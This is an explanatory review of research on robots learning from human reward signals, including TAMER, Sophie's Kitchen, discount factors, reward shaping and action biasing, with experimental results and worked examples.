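A robot with a discount factor of 0 can't learn to repeat a loop of actions to collect future reward, because it compares only the rewards for its next action. Knox and Stone noticed that earlier designers had been moving toward low discount factors without commenting on it. Programmed rewards usually come with a discount factor of 0.9 or more, but Cobot, the chat-room program, used 0.7, Sophie used 0.75, and TAMER, an earlier method of Knox and Stone's, used 0.

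An experiment tested whether the low discount factors were justified. People recruited online trained a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 steps. The robot learned to predict the person's reward and recalculated the value of every cell about 40 times per step, so it came close to maximising the predicted reward. Each of the 42 people in the analysis trained a robot with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1.

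The higher the discount factor, the less often the robot reached the water. Although the groups had only seven to ten people each, the difference between discount factors of 0 and 1 was statistically significant (p = 0.0006), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not. When the researchers inspected what the robots had learned about their teachers, they found a loop with a positive total reward in 35 of the 42 cases. Even among teachers who gave more punishment than praise, half had created such a loop.

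At discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most people gave more punishment than praise. One person training a robot at 0.9 reported that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked". People may have adapted their strategy, although Ho and colleagues found no such adaptation. But these robots also behaved worse, which gave people more to punish, so we can't tell from the balance of praise and punishment whether anyone changed strategy.

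In a separate analysis, Knox and Stone took reward predictions learned from 19 people who had trained the simulated car and gave them to new learners at a range of discount factors. At a discount factor of 0.99, the predictions from 18 of the 19 people led to the worst possible result, a car that never got up the hill in the time allowed, and at 1 all 19 did. The cars with high discount factors collected more predicted human reward than the others while failing at the task. The original teachers had trained a car that maximized only the next reward, so the rewards they gave may have suited low discount factors especially well. The maze experiment doesn't have that problem and showed a similar pattern.

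A short-sighted robot, which considers only the next reward, needs the person to tell it which action is right in every state, directly or through similar situations. The person can't convey a goal like "get to the water" and leave the robot to work out how to reach it.

### Tasks that do not end

Knox and Stone also tried keeping the robot far-sighted but changing what happens at the goal. In the corridor, the robot has a reason to avoid the goal, because reaching it ends the praise. If reaching the goal instead sends the robot back to the start and rewards keep accumulating, a robot that keeps heading for the goal gets +1 on every step. At a discount factor of 0.75, that is worth 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4, compared with 2.29 for shuttling back and forth. A teacher's general positivity also no longer affects which policy is best. Adding 0.5 to every reward raises the value of every policy by the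 same amount, because no policy ends the rewards.

When 107 people trained the maze robot in this version, success no longer depended on the discount factor, except that success was lower when the factor was exactly 1. Knox and Stone describe the result with a factor of 0.99 as the first successful case of a robot learning from live human reward while looking far ahead.

The success depended on recalculating the value of every cell at every step, which is feasible with 30 cells but impractical in a real kitchen. Q-learning and most other practical methods update mainly the states near the robot. With such an algorithm, the typical robot needed 250 steps to find the water for the first time, compared with 70 for the full calculation. Knox and Stone suspect that the positive bias is again the cause. Praise raises the value of visited cells above the zero at which unvisited cells start, so the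 robot keeps returning to places it knows. For practical use, they still recommend short-sighted learning.

Punishing everything would also break the loops, since a robot punished at every step learns to end the attempt quickly. But it may do so by failing. Knox and Stone deliberately created this problem by adding a pit to the maze, closer to the start than the water. Sophie's Kitchen allows the same problem, because putting the eggs in the oven also ends the attempt.

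### Added rewards that leave the best policy alone

If a programmer has already defined the task, the added reward only has to speed up learning without changing what the robot should do in the end. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are guaranteed to do this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for a move from s to s′ adds

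F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the potential in the corridor is minus the distance to the goal, so it is −2 at the start, −1 in the middle and 0 at the goal. With a discount factor of 0.75, the step to the middle earns 0.75 × (−1) + 2 = 1.25, the step back earns 0.75 × (−2) + 1 = −0.5, and the last step to the goal earns 1. A robot that walks to the goal collects 1.25 + 0.75 × 1 = 2. A robot that loops forever between the start and the middle collects (1.25 − 0.75 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5625), which is also 2.

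The totals match because each step adds the potential of the state it enters, and the next step subtracts the same amount, discounted equally. Only the potential of the first state remains, with its sign reversed, and the robot can't change where it started. The total added reward is therefore the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies depends only on the programmer's reward. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy score highest, unless the designer knows something more about the task.

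People have no reason to give rewards that meet this condition. For example, at a discount factor of 0.75, the person who gives +1 for the step to the middle and 0 for the step back would have to give 1.71 for the last step to fit the formula, but this person gives 1. The usual guarantee also requires potentials that stay the same throughout training (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*), and people's feedback shifts.

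Giving each action in each state a potential can convert any human reward into a safe form. The robot learns a second set of action values that predict how much human reward will follow, and uses their negatives as the potentials. Once the predictions are accurate, the added reward at each step equals what the person sent. But the amount left uncancelled now depends on the robot's first action. In the middle of the corridor, finishing at once brings 1 in human reward, while stepping back and then finishing brings 0.75 × 1.75 = 1.31. To restore the guarantee, the robot has to subtract those amounts when it compares the two actions.

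The conversion requires the robot to learn two sets of values from the same limited experience. Until the second set is accurate, the added reward differs from what the person sent. Once both sets are accurate, the subtraction cancels the person's influence completely, so the advice can help only before then.

Letting the human reward fade is simpler, but offers no protection in the meantime. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011) added predicted human reward to a programmed penalty of −1 per step, with a weight that decayed when the person stopped giving feedback. Two of the researchers trained the car, for ten attempts at a time. The car improved at first. Within 50 attempts after training ended, its performance plummeted, and it took about another 100 to recover. The researchers attribute this to the learning algorithm continuing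 to pass the human reward back from state to state after the teacher had left.

Human reward in the form of potentials also cannot define a new task. Every policy collects the same total, so this reward is safe to add to an existing one, but on its own it gives the robot no reason to choose one policy over another.

### Where human reward has worked

The best argument for treating human reward as the robot's own reward is that it can define a task nobody has programmed. Cobot had no other definition of what its users liked, and it still learned that at least one of them liked roll calls. In 2011, Patrick Pilarski and colleagues used human reward to train the controller of a simulated prosthetic arm. No programmer can specify in advance how each wearer will want an arm to move, and most wearers can't program it themselves.

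MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, count both systems as successes for this approach, but add that it forces teachers to make sure their feedback has no loopholes. Conditions were favourable in both cases because neither task had an end point for the learner to avoid, and neither learner looked far ahead. Knox and Stone point out that each of the arm's steps lasted only 5 milliseconds. With its discount factor of 0.99, a reward one second (200 steps) away therefore counted for only 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13% of its full value.

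When the loops are under control, a far-sighted robot can learn the goal from human reward as well as the route. After the maze experiment without an end point, Knox and Stone took the robots that had learned the route and blocked it two cells short of the water. Of the 19 trained at a discount factor of 0.99, nine found another way round. None of those trained at 0 or 0.7 did. The 0.99 group had also done better from cells off the usual route, with 18 of the 19 reaching the water from all ten test positions, although they may have visited more of those cells during training. The detour is harder to explain as repeating praised moves, because nobody had praised those robots for going round an obstacle. At least some of them had therefore learned from the button presses where the person wanted them to go.

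## Does a separate way to guide the next action help?

If people steer the robot with the reward button because they have no other way to steer it, the obvious fix is to give them one. After the first experiment with Sophie's Kitchen, Thomaz added a second signal to the game. The left mouse button still sent rewards, while the right button drew a yellow square around an object to direct the robot's attention to it. In the 2005 paper describing the design, Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal reasoned that a person who steers wants to influence the robot's next action, so the guidance should go to the part of the algorithm that chooses that action.

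### How the robot uses the yellow square

The modified robot repeats five steps:

1. It waits 1.5 seconds for guidance.
2. If the person has put a yellow square on an object, the robot chooses at random among the available actions that involve that object. Otherwise it chooses at random among the actions with the highest estimated values, treating near-ties as equal.
3. It carries out the action and pauses briefly so that the person can react.
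4. It receives the reward, including any human reward.
5. It updates the action's value by ordinary Q-learning.

At the start of the game, the robot stands at the shelf with empty hands and can turn left, turn right, or pick up one of the five objects. All seven actions have a value of zero, so it picks up the bowl one time in seven. If the person puts the yellow square on the bowl, the robot picks it up, because that is the only available action involving the bowl. If the person then sends +1, the value of picking up the bowl rises from 0 to 0.3 (ignoring the penalty for each step), so the praise goes to the action the person meant.

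The guidance itself doesn't change any action value. If the person points to the bowl and then sends no reward, the step penalty of 0.04 lowers the value of picking it up to 0.3 × (−0.04) = −0.012. The next time the robot is in that state without guidance, it is as likely to pick up the bowl as before if it treats such a small difference as a tie, and less likely otherwise. Guidance helps indirectly, by getting the robot sooner to the parts of the task where it can earn reward.

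This also limits the harm from bad guidance. The Q-learning update doesn't depend on who chose the action, so pointing to the wrong object wastes a step but doesn't make the wrong action look valuable. Human reward can make a wrong action look valuable, and the modified robot still adds human reward to its own, so it can still get stuck in a positive reward cycle.

The square often works as a complete instruction, although Thomaz describes it as a way to narrow the robot's options. The robot can hold only one object, so a square on something in front of it usually leaves one possible action. If the robot's hands are empty, it can pick the object up, and if they are full, it can use the held object on it. Of the 28 actions in Thomaz's recipe, 11 are of these two kinds. Ten are turns, which the person can't request because the square works only on objects the robot is facing. In the other seven,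 the robot puts down what it is holding.

### The two tests

Thomaz was the only teacher in the first test and trained ten robots with guidance and ten without, on a shortened task without the stirring. Thomaz gave every robot one positive or negative reward after each action, and also pointed the guided robots to the right object at every opportunity. The test was meant to show how much guidance could help in the best case.

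The second test used the full set of objects and ordinary people recruited from the MIT campus. Eleven of them could give both reward and guidance, and 17 could give only reward.

| Average per robot | Expert, reward only | Expert, reward and guidance | Ordinary users, reward only | Ordinary users, reward and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 6.4 | 4.5 | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions | 151.5 | 92.6 | 816.4 | 368 |
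| Failed attempts | 4.4 | 2.3 | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Failures before the first success | 4.2 | 2.3 | 18.7 | 11.0 |
| Different states visited | 43.5 | 25.9 | 124.4 | 62.7 |

With guidance, the expert's robots needed 30% fewer attempts and 39% fewer actions, and failed 48% less often. The ordinary users' robots needed 49% fewer attempts and 55% fewer actions, and failed 38% less often. Thomaz used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the expected direction, but all these differences would also be significant in a two-tailed test at the usual 5% threshold.

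Guidance also kept the robots closer to the recipe. Thomaz counted a state as useful if it lay on a route to the cake that never revisited a state and was at most 25% longer than the shortest route. Robots with guidance from ordinary users spent 72% of their time in useful states, compared with 60% for the others.

Subtracting failed attempts from the total leaves about two attempts for the expert's robots in either condition, so the whole reduction in attempts came from avoiding failures. For ordinary users' robots, it leaves about 9.6 with reward only and 2.8 with guidance, so roughly half of the reduction came from needing, or getting, fewer successful attempts.

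One possible reason is that guidance kept leading the robot along the same route, so each success strengthened the same actions. Another is that players, who decided when to stop, stopped sooner with guidance because a robot that succeeds while someone points to the right objects may look more capable than it is. Every player's robot took a final test without help, which could distinguish between these explanations, but Thomaz's comparison covers only the training.

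Guidance also reduces time by less than it reduces actions, because the robot with guidance waits 1.5 seconds before each action. The original game took about 30 minutes for 816 actions, or roughly 2.2 seconds per action. At that speed, 368 actions with the extra wait would take about 23 minutes. That would save about a quarter of the time, compared with 55% of the actions. The wait would matter much less for a physical robot with slower actions. If each action took ten seconds plus the wait, guidance would save about 48% of the time.

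### Two channels against one

Both tests compare reward plus guidance with reward alone, so they can't show whether guidance teaches better than human reward. Finding that out would require a third group with guidance but no reward button, which Thomaz didn't include. That group's robots could still learn from the programmed reward for baking a cake.

The extra signal also gives the robot a lot of information. When the robot chooses at random among seven actions and only one is right, six out of seven accurate rewards show only that it made a mistake, not what it should have done. A yellow square can identify the right action before the robot makes any mistake. It would be surprising if adding this signal to the same reward button didn't help, since the instructions gave every teacher the recipe.

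Another problem in the test with ordinary users is that the people without guidance may have come from the earlier experiment. Thomaz recruited "additional people" to use guidance and compared their records with those of a second group, but doesn't explain in the thesis where the second group came from. Only one of the 18 people in the earlier experiment failed to teach the robot, and leaving that person out would give 17, the size of the second group. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Thomaz reused the earlier group.

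Reusing that group would rule out random assignment, which Thomaz describes for the later online experiments but not for this one. The two groups would also have used different interfaces, because Thomaz removed object rewards when adding guidance. Many people had used object rewards to steer the robot, so some of the improvement could have come from removing those misdirected rewards. Leaving out an unsuccessful teacher would instead shrink the measured improvement, by making the reward-only group look better.

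The expert test avoids most of these problems. The teacher was the same in both conditions, and every reward followed the action it judged, so guidance must have done more than prevent misdirected rewards. The test's weakness is that the teacher had designed the system and knew what result to expect, although the strict protocol left little chance to favour either condition. Together, the tests give good reason to add guidance to a reward button, but the 55% reduction in actions is a much less reliable estimate of how much guidance helps.

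### Encouragement and undoing

Thomaz and Breazeal's 2005 design also had a third signal, for motivation. If people praise so much because they want to encourage the robot, a separate signal would let them do that without rating a particular action. At that stage, the algorithm treated motivation the same as ordinary reward, and the purpose was to find out whether people would use the signal.

Thomaz and Breazeal later tested it in *Teachable Robots* (2008), which also covers the guidance experiment. According to a summary by MacQuarrie (2012), positive and negative rewards became more balanced in number when people could direct a reward at the robot itself. This supports the idea that some of the earlier praise was encouragement. A robot that received encouragement separately could leave it out of its estimates. The summary gives no figures and doesn't report whether the robots learned better.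 The first experiment with virtual dogs showed that more balanced rewards wouldn't be enough to prevent positive reward cycles.

The "undo" response, in which the robot reverses an action that the person has just punished, needs no new button. But the robot can't reverse an action that used one object on another, such as adding eggs to flour.

Undoing a punished action helps because, in Q-learning, the punishment affects the robot's choices only when the robot returns to the state where it took that action. If every value is zero and the person sends −1 after the robot picks up the spoon, the value of that action falls to about −0.3, but the robot may not return to the same state for a long time. If it puts the spoon straight back, it returns at once and can choose something else while the person is still watching.

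As well as reducing failures, undoing cut the number of different states the robot visited from 48.3 to 42 on average. The total number of actions in training fell from 256 to 224, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. These gains are smaller than those ordinary users achieved with guidance, but the percentages aren't directly comparable because the online task was shorter. This test gives better evidence of what caused the improvement, because Thomaz assigned people to the two versions at random and everyone had the same reward button. The difference was that the undo version used a negative reward to choose the next action as well as to judge the last one.

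Undoing the last action isn't always the right response to a complaint. Thomaz also worked with Leonardo, a humanoid robot that learned tasks such as switching on a set of buttons from spoken instructions. If the person said "Not quite" after Leonardo performed a task, it treated the task as unfinished and waited for the person to lead it through the missing steps. Reversing its last action would have undone correct work. A more recent paper, *The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning*, removes the need for the robot to guess by giving people an explicit "fallback" option, which returns the robot to an earlier point where it can resume learning.

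### Showing the next action first

To guide a robot well, a person needs to know when it needs help. Thomaz therefore had the robot Sophie look for one second at the object of each action it was considering. When Sophie had several good options, it looked around for longer before acting than when it had only one.

In an online test, Thomaz randomly assigned people to a robot that did this or to one that waited. People with the first robot gave 48% of their guidance when it had three or more equally good options, compared with 36% for people with the robot that waited. They gave 79% of their guidance when it had three or fewer, compared with 85%. The shares add up to more than 100% because both include cases with exactly three options. In a two-tailed test, the increase from 36% to 48% would narrowly miss the 5% significance threshold.

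People may have used the robot's gaze to tell when it was uncertain, as Thomaz concludes. They also had more time to help at those moments, because the robot took longer to look at more objects, whereas the other robot always waited the same amount of time. Testing a robot that waited longer when uncertain but didn't look at anything would show how much of the effect came from the gaze.

If a robot shows what it is about to do, a person can judge the action before it happens. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012) built a system around this idea in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*. They suggest that people who appear to reward future actions may be responding to an inferred intention. For example, someone who sees a dog edging towards a steak will scold it before it has done anything wrong.

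Their robot, Nexi, is a humanoid on a two-wheeled base. It could move forward or backward, turn left or right, or stay still. While carrying out one action, it spoke the name of the next. The person had four buttons, two for rewarding or punishing the current action and two for the announced one. Feedback about the next action still counted as reward, but the separate buttons let the person show which action it was for.

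The learning algorithm was TAMER, which predicts the reward a person would give for each action and chooses the action with the highest prediction. For an ordinary button press, it spreads the credit over the robot's recent actions to allow for the person's delay in responding. Knox and colleagues added a separate record for announced actions. When the person presses an intention button, the algorithm creates a training example from the robot's predicted next state, the action planned for that state and the person's reward. It then combines these examples with the ordinary ones.

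If Sophie worked this way, it might announce "put the eggs in the oven" while turning towards the oven. A press of −1 on the intention button would lower the predicted reward for that action at the oven, so the robot could learn to avoid the mistake without making it. Even harmless mistakes take time to correct on a physical robot. Knox and colleagues noticed that Nexi lost considerable time returning to where it had been before a bad action.

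Judging an announced action takes less knowledge than giving guidance, because the person only has to recognise a bad plan, but it also conveys less information. If the robot has seven options, only one of which is right, and announces them in random order until the person approves, the person will have to reject three on average. With guidance, a single yellow square could have pointed to the right one. Judging announced actions also depends on the robot predicting its next state correctly, since otherwise the reward will apply to the wrong situation. And the person has to react before the current action ends, which may be difficult if that action is short.

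Knox and colleagues demonstrated TAMER on a robot by training the physical Nexi to face a person and to keep its distance, and a simulated version to follow or avoid someone. The version with intention buttons was a prototype, and they had not yet run the experiments comparing training with and without the buttons. They also planned to replace the spoken announcements with movements of the eyes, head and torso, and to use the pitch and volume of the person's voice to tell whether a comment concerned the current action or the next.

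*Supervised autonomy for online learning in human-robot interaction* (Senft, Baxter and colleagues, 2017) later tested a different way of involving the person before the robot makes a mistake. It compared interactive reinforcement learning with SPARC, which gives the person full control over the robot's actions and uses no explicit rewards. The robot learned faster and more safely with SPARC, and the person's workload wasn't high. But people using SPARC can replace a bad action with a better one, while Nexi's intention buttons only let them approve or reject it. The result is therefore stronger evidence for letting people correct a robot than for letting them score its plans.

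## Does the same human signal work better in the reward or in the choice of action?

To find out how an algorithm should use an ordinary button press, an experiment must keep the presses the same and change only how the algorithm uses them. Tests of a yellow square or an intention button can't do this, because those features change what people can tell the robot. Ho and colleagues nearly did it with their virtual dogs, but different people trained each learner, so the presses differed too. Brad Knox and Peter Stone fitted a model to one person's training session and gave the same model to several learning algorithms.

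### How TAMER models the teacher

The model comes from TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), the learning algorithm that Nexi used. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) starts from the idea that a teacher can consider an action's long-term effects before judging it. Someone who praises Sophie for picking up the eggs knows that the cake needs eggs, so the "+1" already takes the future into account. TAMER therefore treats human reward as a complete judgement of an action that arrives slightly late.

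Each time the person presses a button, the algorithm works out which recent actions the press refers to and labels them with the reward. It then uses regression, which fits a function to labelled examples, to update Ĥ(s, a), its prediction of the human reward for action a in state s. If the person presses nothing, Ĥ doesn't change, because the person may be satisfied or may have looked away.

The robot takes the action with the highest predicted human reward and doesn't count reward for later actions, so it has no incentive to repeat a cycle of actions to collect positive reward. It usually doesn't need random exploration. If it keeps doing the wrong thing, the person keeps punishing it until the predicted reward for that action falls below that of another.

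Knox and Stone consider human reward closer to an action value than to an ordinary reward. In the kitchen, the programmed reward is 0 for both picking up the eggs and turning to the table, so it doesn't distinguish the better action from the worse one. Action values are higher for the better action, and so is Ĥ if the person judges well. But Ĥ and action values are on different scales, because Ĥ depends on how the person uses the buttons. For TAMER, only the order of the predictions matters, so 0.6 and 0.1 lead to the same choice as 6 and 1.

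### Which action was the press for?

In Tetris, where the program took less than one action per second, TAMER could credit each press to the latest action. The simulated car in Knox and Stone's other task acted about every 0.15 seconds, which is faster than anyone can react. For fast tasks, TAMER models the person's delay as a probability distribution and gives each action a share of the credit equal to the probability that the press referred to it.

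Knox, Stone and Breazeal treated all delays between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds as equally likely in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*. An action's share of the credit for a button press is the fraction it occupies of the window from 0.8 to 0.2 seconds before the press. An action that lasts 0.15 seconds, entirely inside this 0.6-second window, gets 0.15 / 0.6, or 25%, so a press of +1 adds 0.25 to its label. An action that began less than 0.2 seconds before the press gets no credit.

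Their robot, again Nexi, moved forward for 1.5 seconds at a time and turned for 2.5. If the person pressed a button half a second after Nexi switched actions, the window covered 0.3 seconds of the new action and 0.3 seconds of the old one, so each got half the credit. Nexi also took a moment to visibly start a new action, so a person could judge one action while the algorithm credited another. The researchers made the actions long enough for people to respond to what they could see.

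The window reaches back less than a second, so TAMER can't by itself trace a good result to an action taken much earlier. It relies on the person to have made that connection already.

This makes learning fast at the start. Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, and by the third game their programs cleared an average of 66 lines. Knox and Stone's own reinforcement learning program reached only about 30 after hundreds of games. But other methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. It therefore made sense to combine human reward, which gave TAMER its fast start, with task reward, which allowed a higher final score.

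### Four ways to combine human and task reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) compares four ways of using Ĥ when a programmer has already defined a task reward R. The weight β sets how much influence Ĥ has.

- Reward shaping, as described earlier, adds the prediction to the task reward: R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + βĤ(s, a).
- Q augmentation adds it to the action value wherever the algorithm uses that value, including when it learns: Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a).
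- Action biasing uses the same sum, Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a), but only to choose an action.
- Control sharing lets Ĥ choose the action with probability min(β, 1) and otherwise leaves the choice to the ordinary algorithm.

Suppose Sophie is at the shelf with flour in the bowl and has wrongly learned to prefer turning to the table, with an estimated action value of 0.20, over picking up the eggs, with 0.10. The model of the teacher predicts +0.5 for the eggs and −0.5 for turning. With β = 0.4, the weighted predictions are +0.2 and −0.2.

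With action biasing, picking up the eggs scores 0.10 + 0.2 = 0.30 and turning scores 0.20 − 0.2 = 0, so the robot picks up the eggs. Q augmentation produces the same choice. With control sharing, the robot picks up the eggs 40% of the time and otherwise follows its own preference for turning.

Reward shaping has no effect on this choice, because the stored values are still 0.10 and 0.20. The value of turning to the table changes only after the robot turns and receives the extra −0.2. If that value would otherwise have stayed at 0.20, the earlier learning rate of 0.3 brings it down to 0.14 after one turn and 0.098 after a second, so the robot doesn't pick up the eggs until its third visit.

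The methods also differ in what the robot learns once it picks up the eggs. Suppose the best action in the next state has a value of 0.40 and a predicted human reward of +0.5. With a discount factor of 0.75, picking up the eggs has a value of 0.30 based on the task reward alone.

| Method | Choice on the first visit | Value of picking up the eggs after doing so once |
|---|---|---|
| No human signal | turn | 0.16 |
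| Reward shaping | turn | 0.22 |
| Q augmentation | eggs | 0.145 |
| Action biasing | eggs | 0.16 |
| Control sharing | eggs, with probability 0.4 | 0.16 |

Action biasing and control sharing change which actions the robot takes but not what it learns from the results. Reward shaping moves the value estimate towards 0.50 instead of 0.30, and any human reward predicted for later steps raises it further. Q augmentation adds the next action's bonus and subtracts the current one's, much as Ng and colleagues do with potentials.

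### Mountain car and cart pole

Mountain car is the simulated hill task from the earlier experiments. The car lacks the power to drive straight up, so it has to rock back and forth to build momentum. It receives a reward of −1 for each step. In cart pole, a moving cart balances a pole and receives +1 for each step the pole stays up.

The human models for mountain car came from two of the 19 people who had trained the car. One had produced the best-performing model, and the other had produced one near the middle. The researchers had selected these two teachers for an earlier study, Knox and Stone (2010), *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*. One of the researchers trained the only model for cart pole.

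The learning algorithm was SARSA(λ), a relative of Q-learning that uses the value of the action the robot actually takes next and also updates the values of earlier actions. To succeed fully, a combination had to meet four criteria by beating both SARSA(λ) alone and TAMER alone in total reward over the run and in performance at the end. A run lasted 500 attempts for mountain car and 150 for cart pole.

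| Method | Mountain car | Cart pole |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | met all four | met all four |
| Control sharing | met all four | met all four |
| Q augmentation | met three, missing total reward against TAMER | met all four, but did significantly worse than action biasing and control sharing |
| Reward shaping | met three, missing total reward against TAMER | no significant change from SARSA(λ) alone |

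These results use the best weight for each method, which a designer can find only by trying many. That is easy in simulation but not with a physical robot, so Knox and Stone also examined each method over a range of weights. They considered how badly it did at its worst weight, how wide a range of weights helped, and whether any single weight worked on both tasks. Action biasing and control sharing again did best, followed by Q augmentation and then reward shaping.

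Action biasing tolerates a large weight because the robot still learns action values from the task reward alone, even when β is so large that it always takes the action Ĥ rates highest, as it would under TAMER. With reward shaping, a very large β makes the robot learn action values based mainly on the reward predicted by Ĥ, its model of the teacher, and those values can remain after β has shrunk.

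### Directing the choice or protecting the learning

Knox and Stone concluded that human input helped more when it affected the choice of action more directly and changed the learning update less. The support is stronger for the claim about the update. Action biasing and Q augmentation choose actions by the same formula, so the advantage of action biasing must come from not changing the update.

The first half is harder to isolate. Unlike reward shaping, Q augmentation affects the choice of action, but the two methods also change the update differently. The bonuses largely cancel from one step to the next in Q augmentation, while they accumulate in reward shaping. Q augmentation's better performance could come from either difference.

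The 2011 study by Knox and colleagues, in which reward-shaped cars got worse soon after training ended, also tested action biasing. Those cars improved as soon as training began and did not collapse afterwards. They averaged about 98 to 104 steps per attempt, depending on when training started and on the quality of the human model, compared with 131 to 162 for reward shaping. Some of the human models were so flawed that a car following them alone would have driven back and forth forever from certain starting positions, but even these models did no noticeable harm under action biasing. The comparison wasn't perfectly even, because the weight was 100 for action biasing and 10 for reward shaping, although each was the largest that had worked for that method before.

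The researchers explain the difference with a short piece of algebra. Leaving out the weight, a robot trained by reward shaping learns the total of two discounted sums:

Q = Q_R + Q_Ĥ, where Q_Ĥ = Ĥ₀ + γĤ₁ + γ²Ĥ₂ + …

Q_R is the value of future task reward, and Ĥ₀, Ĥ₁ and so on are the predicted human rewards for the current and later actions. If the designer keeps the discount factor for task reward but sets it to 0 for human reward, only the first human term remains, and the total becomes Q_R + Ĥ(s, a). This is the formula for action biasing.

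Mountain car used a discount factor of 1. If the model predicts +1 for each of the next 100 steps, reward shaping adds 100 to the value of the current action and action biasing adds 1. If the person has already considered the future when judging each action, reward shaping counts the same future benefits repeatedly.

One of the eight methods in the 2010 study gives more direct evidence about what information the button presses contained. It used Ĥ to estimate how good each state was and rewarded the car for moving to better ones, and it had the least effect of the eight. Knox and Stone took this to mean that human reward carries information about which action is better in a given state, but little about which states are better to be in. They acknowledge that the teachers may have adapted to TAMER, which does not use information about how good a state is.

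This possibility affects the main comparison as well as the earlier test of discount factors. The teachers had trained a robot that considered only its next human reward. This may favour action biasing and control sharing, because they use the model in nearly the same way as that robot did.

### When the result might not hold

Both tasks are simple simulations, and an expert trained the only cart-pole model. The benefit also depends on the robot's initial estimates. In the 2010 study, SARSA(λ) alone learned best when every action value started at 0, which is far too high for mountain car. The combined methods generally did better starting from about −120. When values start too high, trying an action lowers its estimate, so a robot that follows its teacher's advice lowers its estimates of the recommended actions while those of untried actions stay too high.

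More basically, the task reward has to be right. Knox and Stone treated it as the sole definition of success. If the programmer had forgotten to penalise spilled flour, shrinking β would gradually remove the influence of the teacher's objections to spilling it. With no task reward, action biasing reduces to TAMER, and the comparison between these methods no longer applies.

People also sometimes teach a robot that has already started learning on its own. For their 2012 paper, Knox and Stone built a version in which the weight on Ĥ rises in situations like those the person has recently trained, and falls when training stops. Even when one of the researchers began training the cart only after 25 attempts, control sharing earned almost twice the reward of SARSA(λ) alone, though three runs per condition were too few to test for significance. The researchers also warn that control sharing switches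 abruptly between two policies, which can make a robot's behaviour erratic and hard to judge. Action biasing avoids these switches by nudging the robot's choice of action.

### From TAMER to neural networks

The original TAMER used simple models that couldn't handle camera images. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced them with a neural network and tested it on an Atari bowling game. To make learning possible in minutes, they first trained part of the network to compress two game images from 51,200 numbers to 100. They also stored every button press and reused it many times. Their credit window was much wider, from 0.2 to 4 seconds.

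Nine people each trained the program for 15 minutes, after ten minutes of practice. Six of the resulting programs bowled better than their teachers, and the average score was higher than a professional game tester's. Five people trained the original TAMER on the same images and made no progress. Deep TAMER showed that the approach could handle a much larger task, but it used no task reward, so it couldn't show where human reward works best.

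Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) compared the two uses in *DQN-TAMER*. They combined Deep TAMER with a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network. Their program used action biasing. It chose the action with the highest weighted sum of Q and Ĥ, and the weight on Ĥ shrank at every step. They compared this program with a DQN that added the feedback to its reward.

The teacher was a computer program that sent +1 when the robot moved closer to its goal and −1 otherwise. When this feedback arrived immediately, the robot learned faster with reward shaping than with a DQN alone. When it arrived up to two steps late, reward shaping no longer helped, but DQN-TAMER still did well.

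This looks like a repeat of the 2012 result, but it could also come from a difference in how the two methods assigned credit. DQN-TAMER spread each signal over several recent actions, whereas the reward-shaping version appears to have treated each one as immediate. Reward shaping with the same credit assignment might have kept its advantage. The simulated teacher was also unusually favourable to reward shaping in one respect, because it punished every step away from the goal and so gave little incentive to loop. Poole and Lee caution that such feedback may not represent human feedback, which leans towards praise and changes over time.

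Poor feedback can also make action biasing harmful. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2021), in *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces*, tested DQN-TAMER on a simulated robot arm with 100 randomly chosen settings. When only 60% of the simulated feedback was correct, the arm did 6% worse than with no feedback. They had not adjusted the weight on Ĥ for the feedback's accuracy, because DQN-TAMER has no rule for doing so.

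### Human reward returns to the reward function

The most substantial recent evidence for reward shaping is *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024). Fifty people with no training in the method rated a program continuously by moving a mouse over a scale, and the algorithm added each rating to the task reward. The tasks were bowling, finding treasure in a maze and catching an opponent at hide-and-seek. Ten minutes of feedback raised the success rate by up to 30% over reinforcement learning alone.

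Zhang and colleagues also compared their method with a version of Deep TAMER, which received ordinary positive or negative presses and used no task reward. The two methods therefore differed in the human signal, how they used it, and what other information they received.

Their tasks also removed much of the danger of reward shaping. In the maze and in hide-and-seek, each step lost the learner 1 point and success earned it 10, while the ratings ran from −1 to 1. Full approval at every step could only cancel the step penalty, so the learner gained nothing by avoiding the goal. Reward shaping may be adequate when the task reward outweighs the teacher's praise.

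Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reused the recordings from those 50 people, so the human signal stayed the same. They found that people gave very different ratings to similar behaviour at different times. They compared ratings given within the same five seconds and trained a model to predict which behaviour the person preferred. This produced better learning after the people had left than training a model to predict the ratings themselves. But both models supplied rewards, so the study doesn't test whether the ratings would have worked better in the choice of action.

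Designers in 2026 still disagree about where human input belongs. *EvoHIL* (2026), a method for robots that learn with human help, improves the program that recognises success rather than adding a shaping term, because an unverified term can alter the task. According to Bahrpeyma, the central theoretical contribution of this line of work is the recognition that human feedback isn't an ordinary reward. Neither source compares the four methods on the same human signal, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2012 experiment with neural networks and ordinary teachers. The recordings from GUIDE would be a good place to start, since they contain ratings from 50 people on tasks that already have a programmed reward.

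## Can feedback be read as evidence about which action is right?

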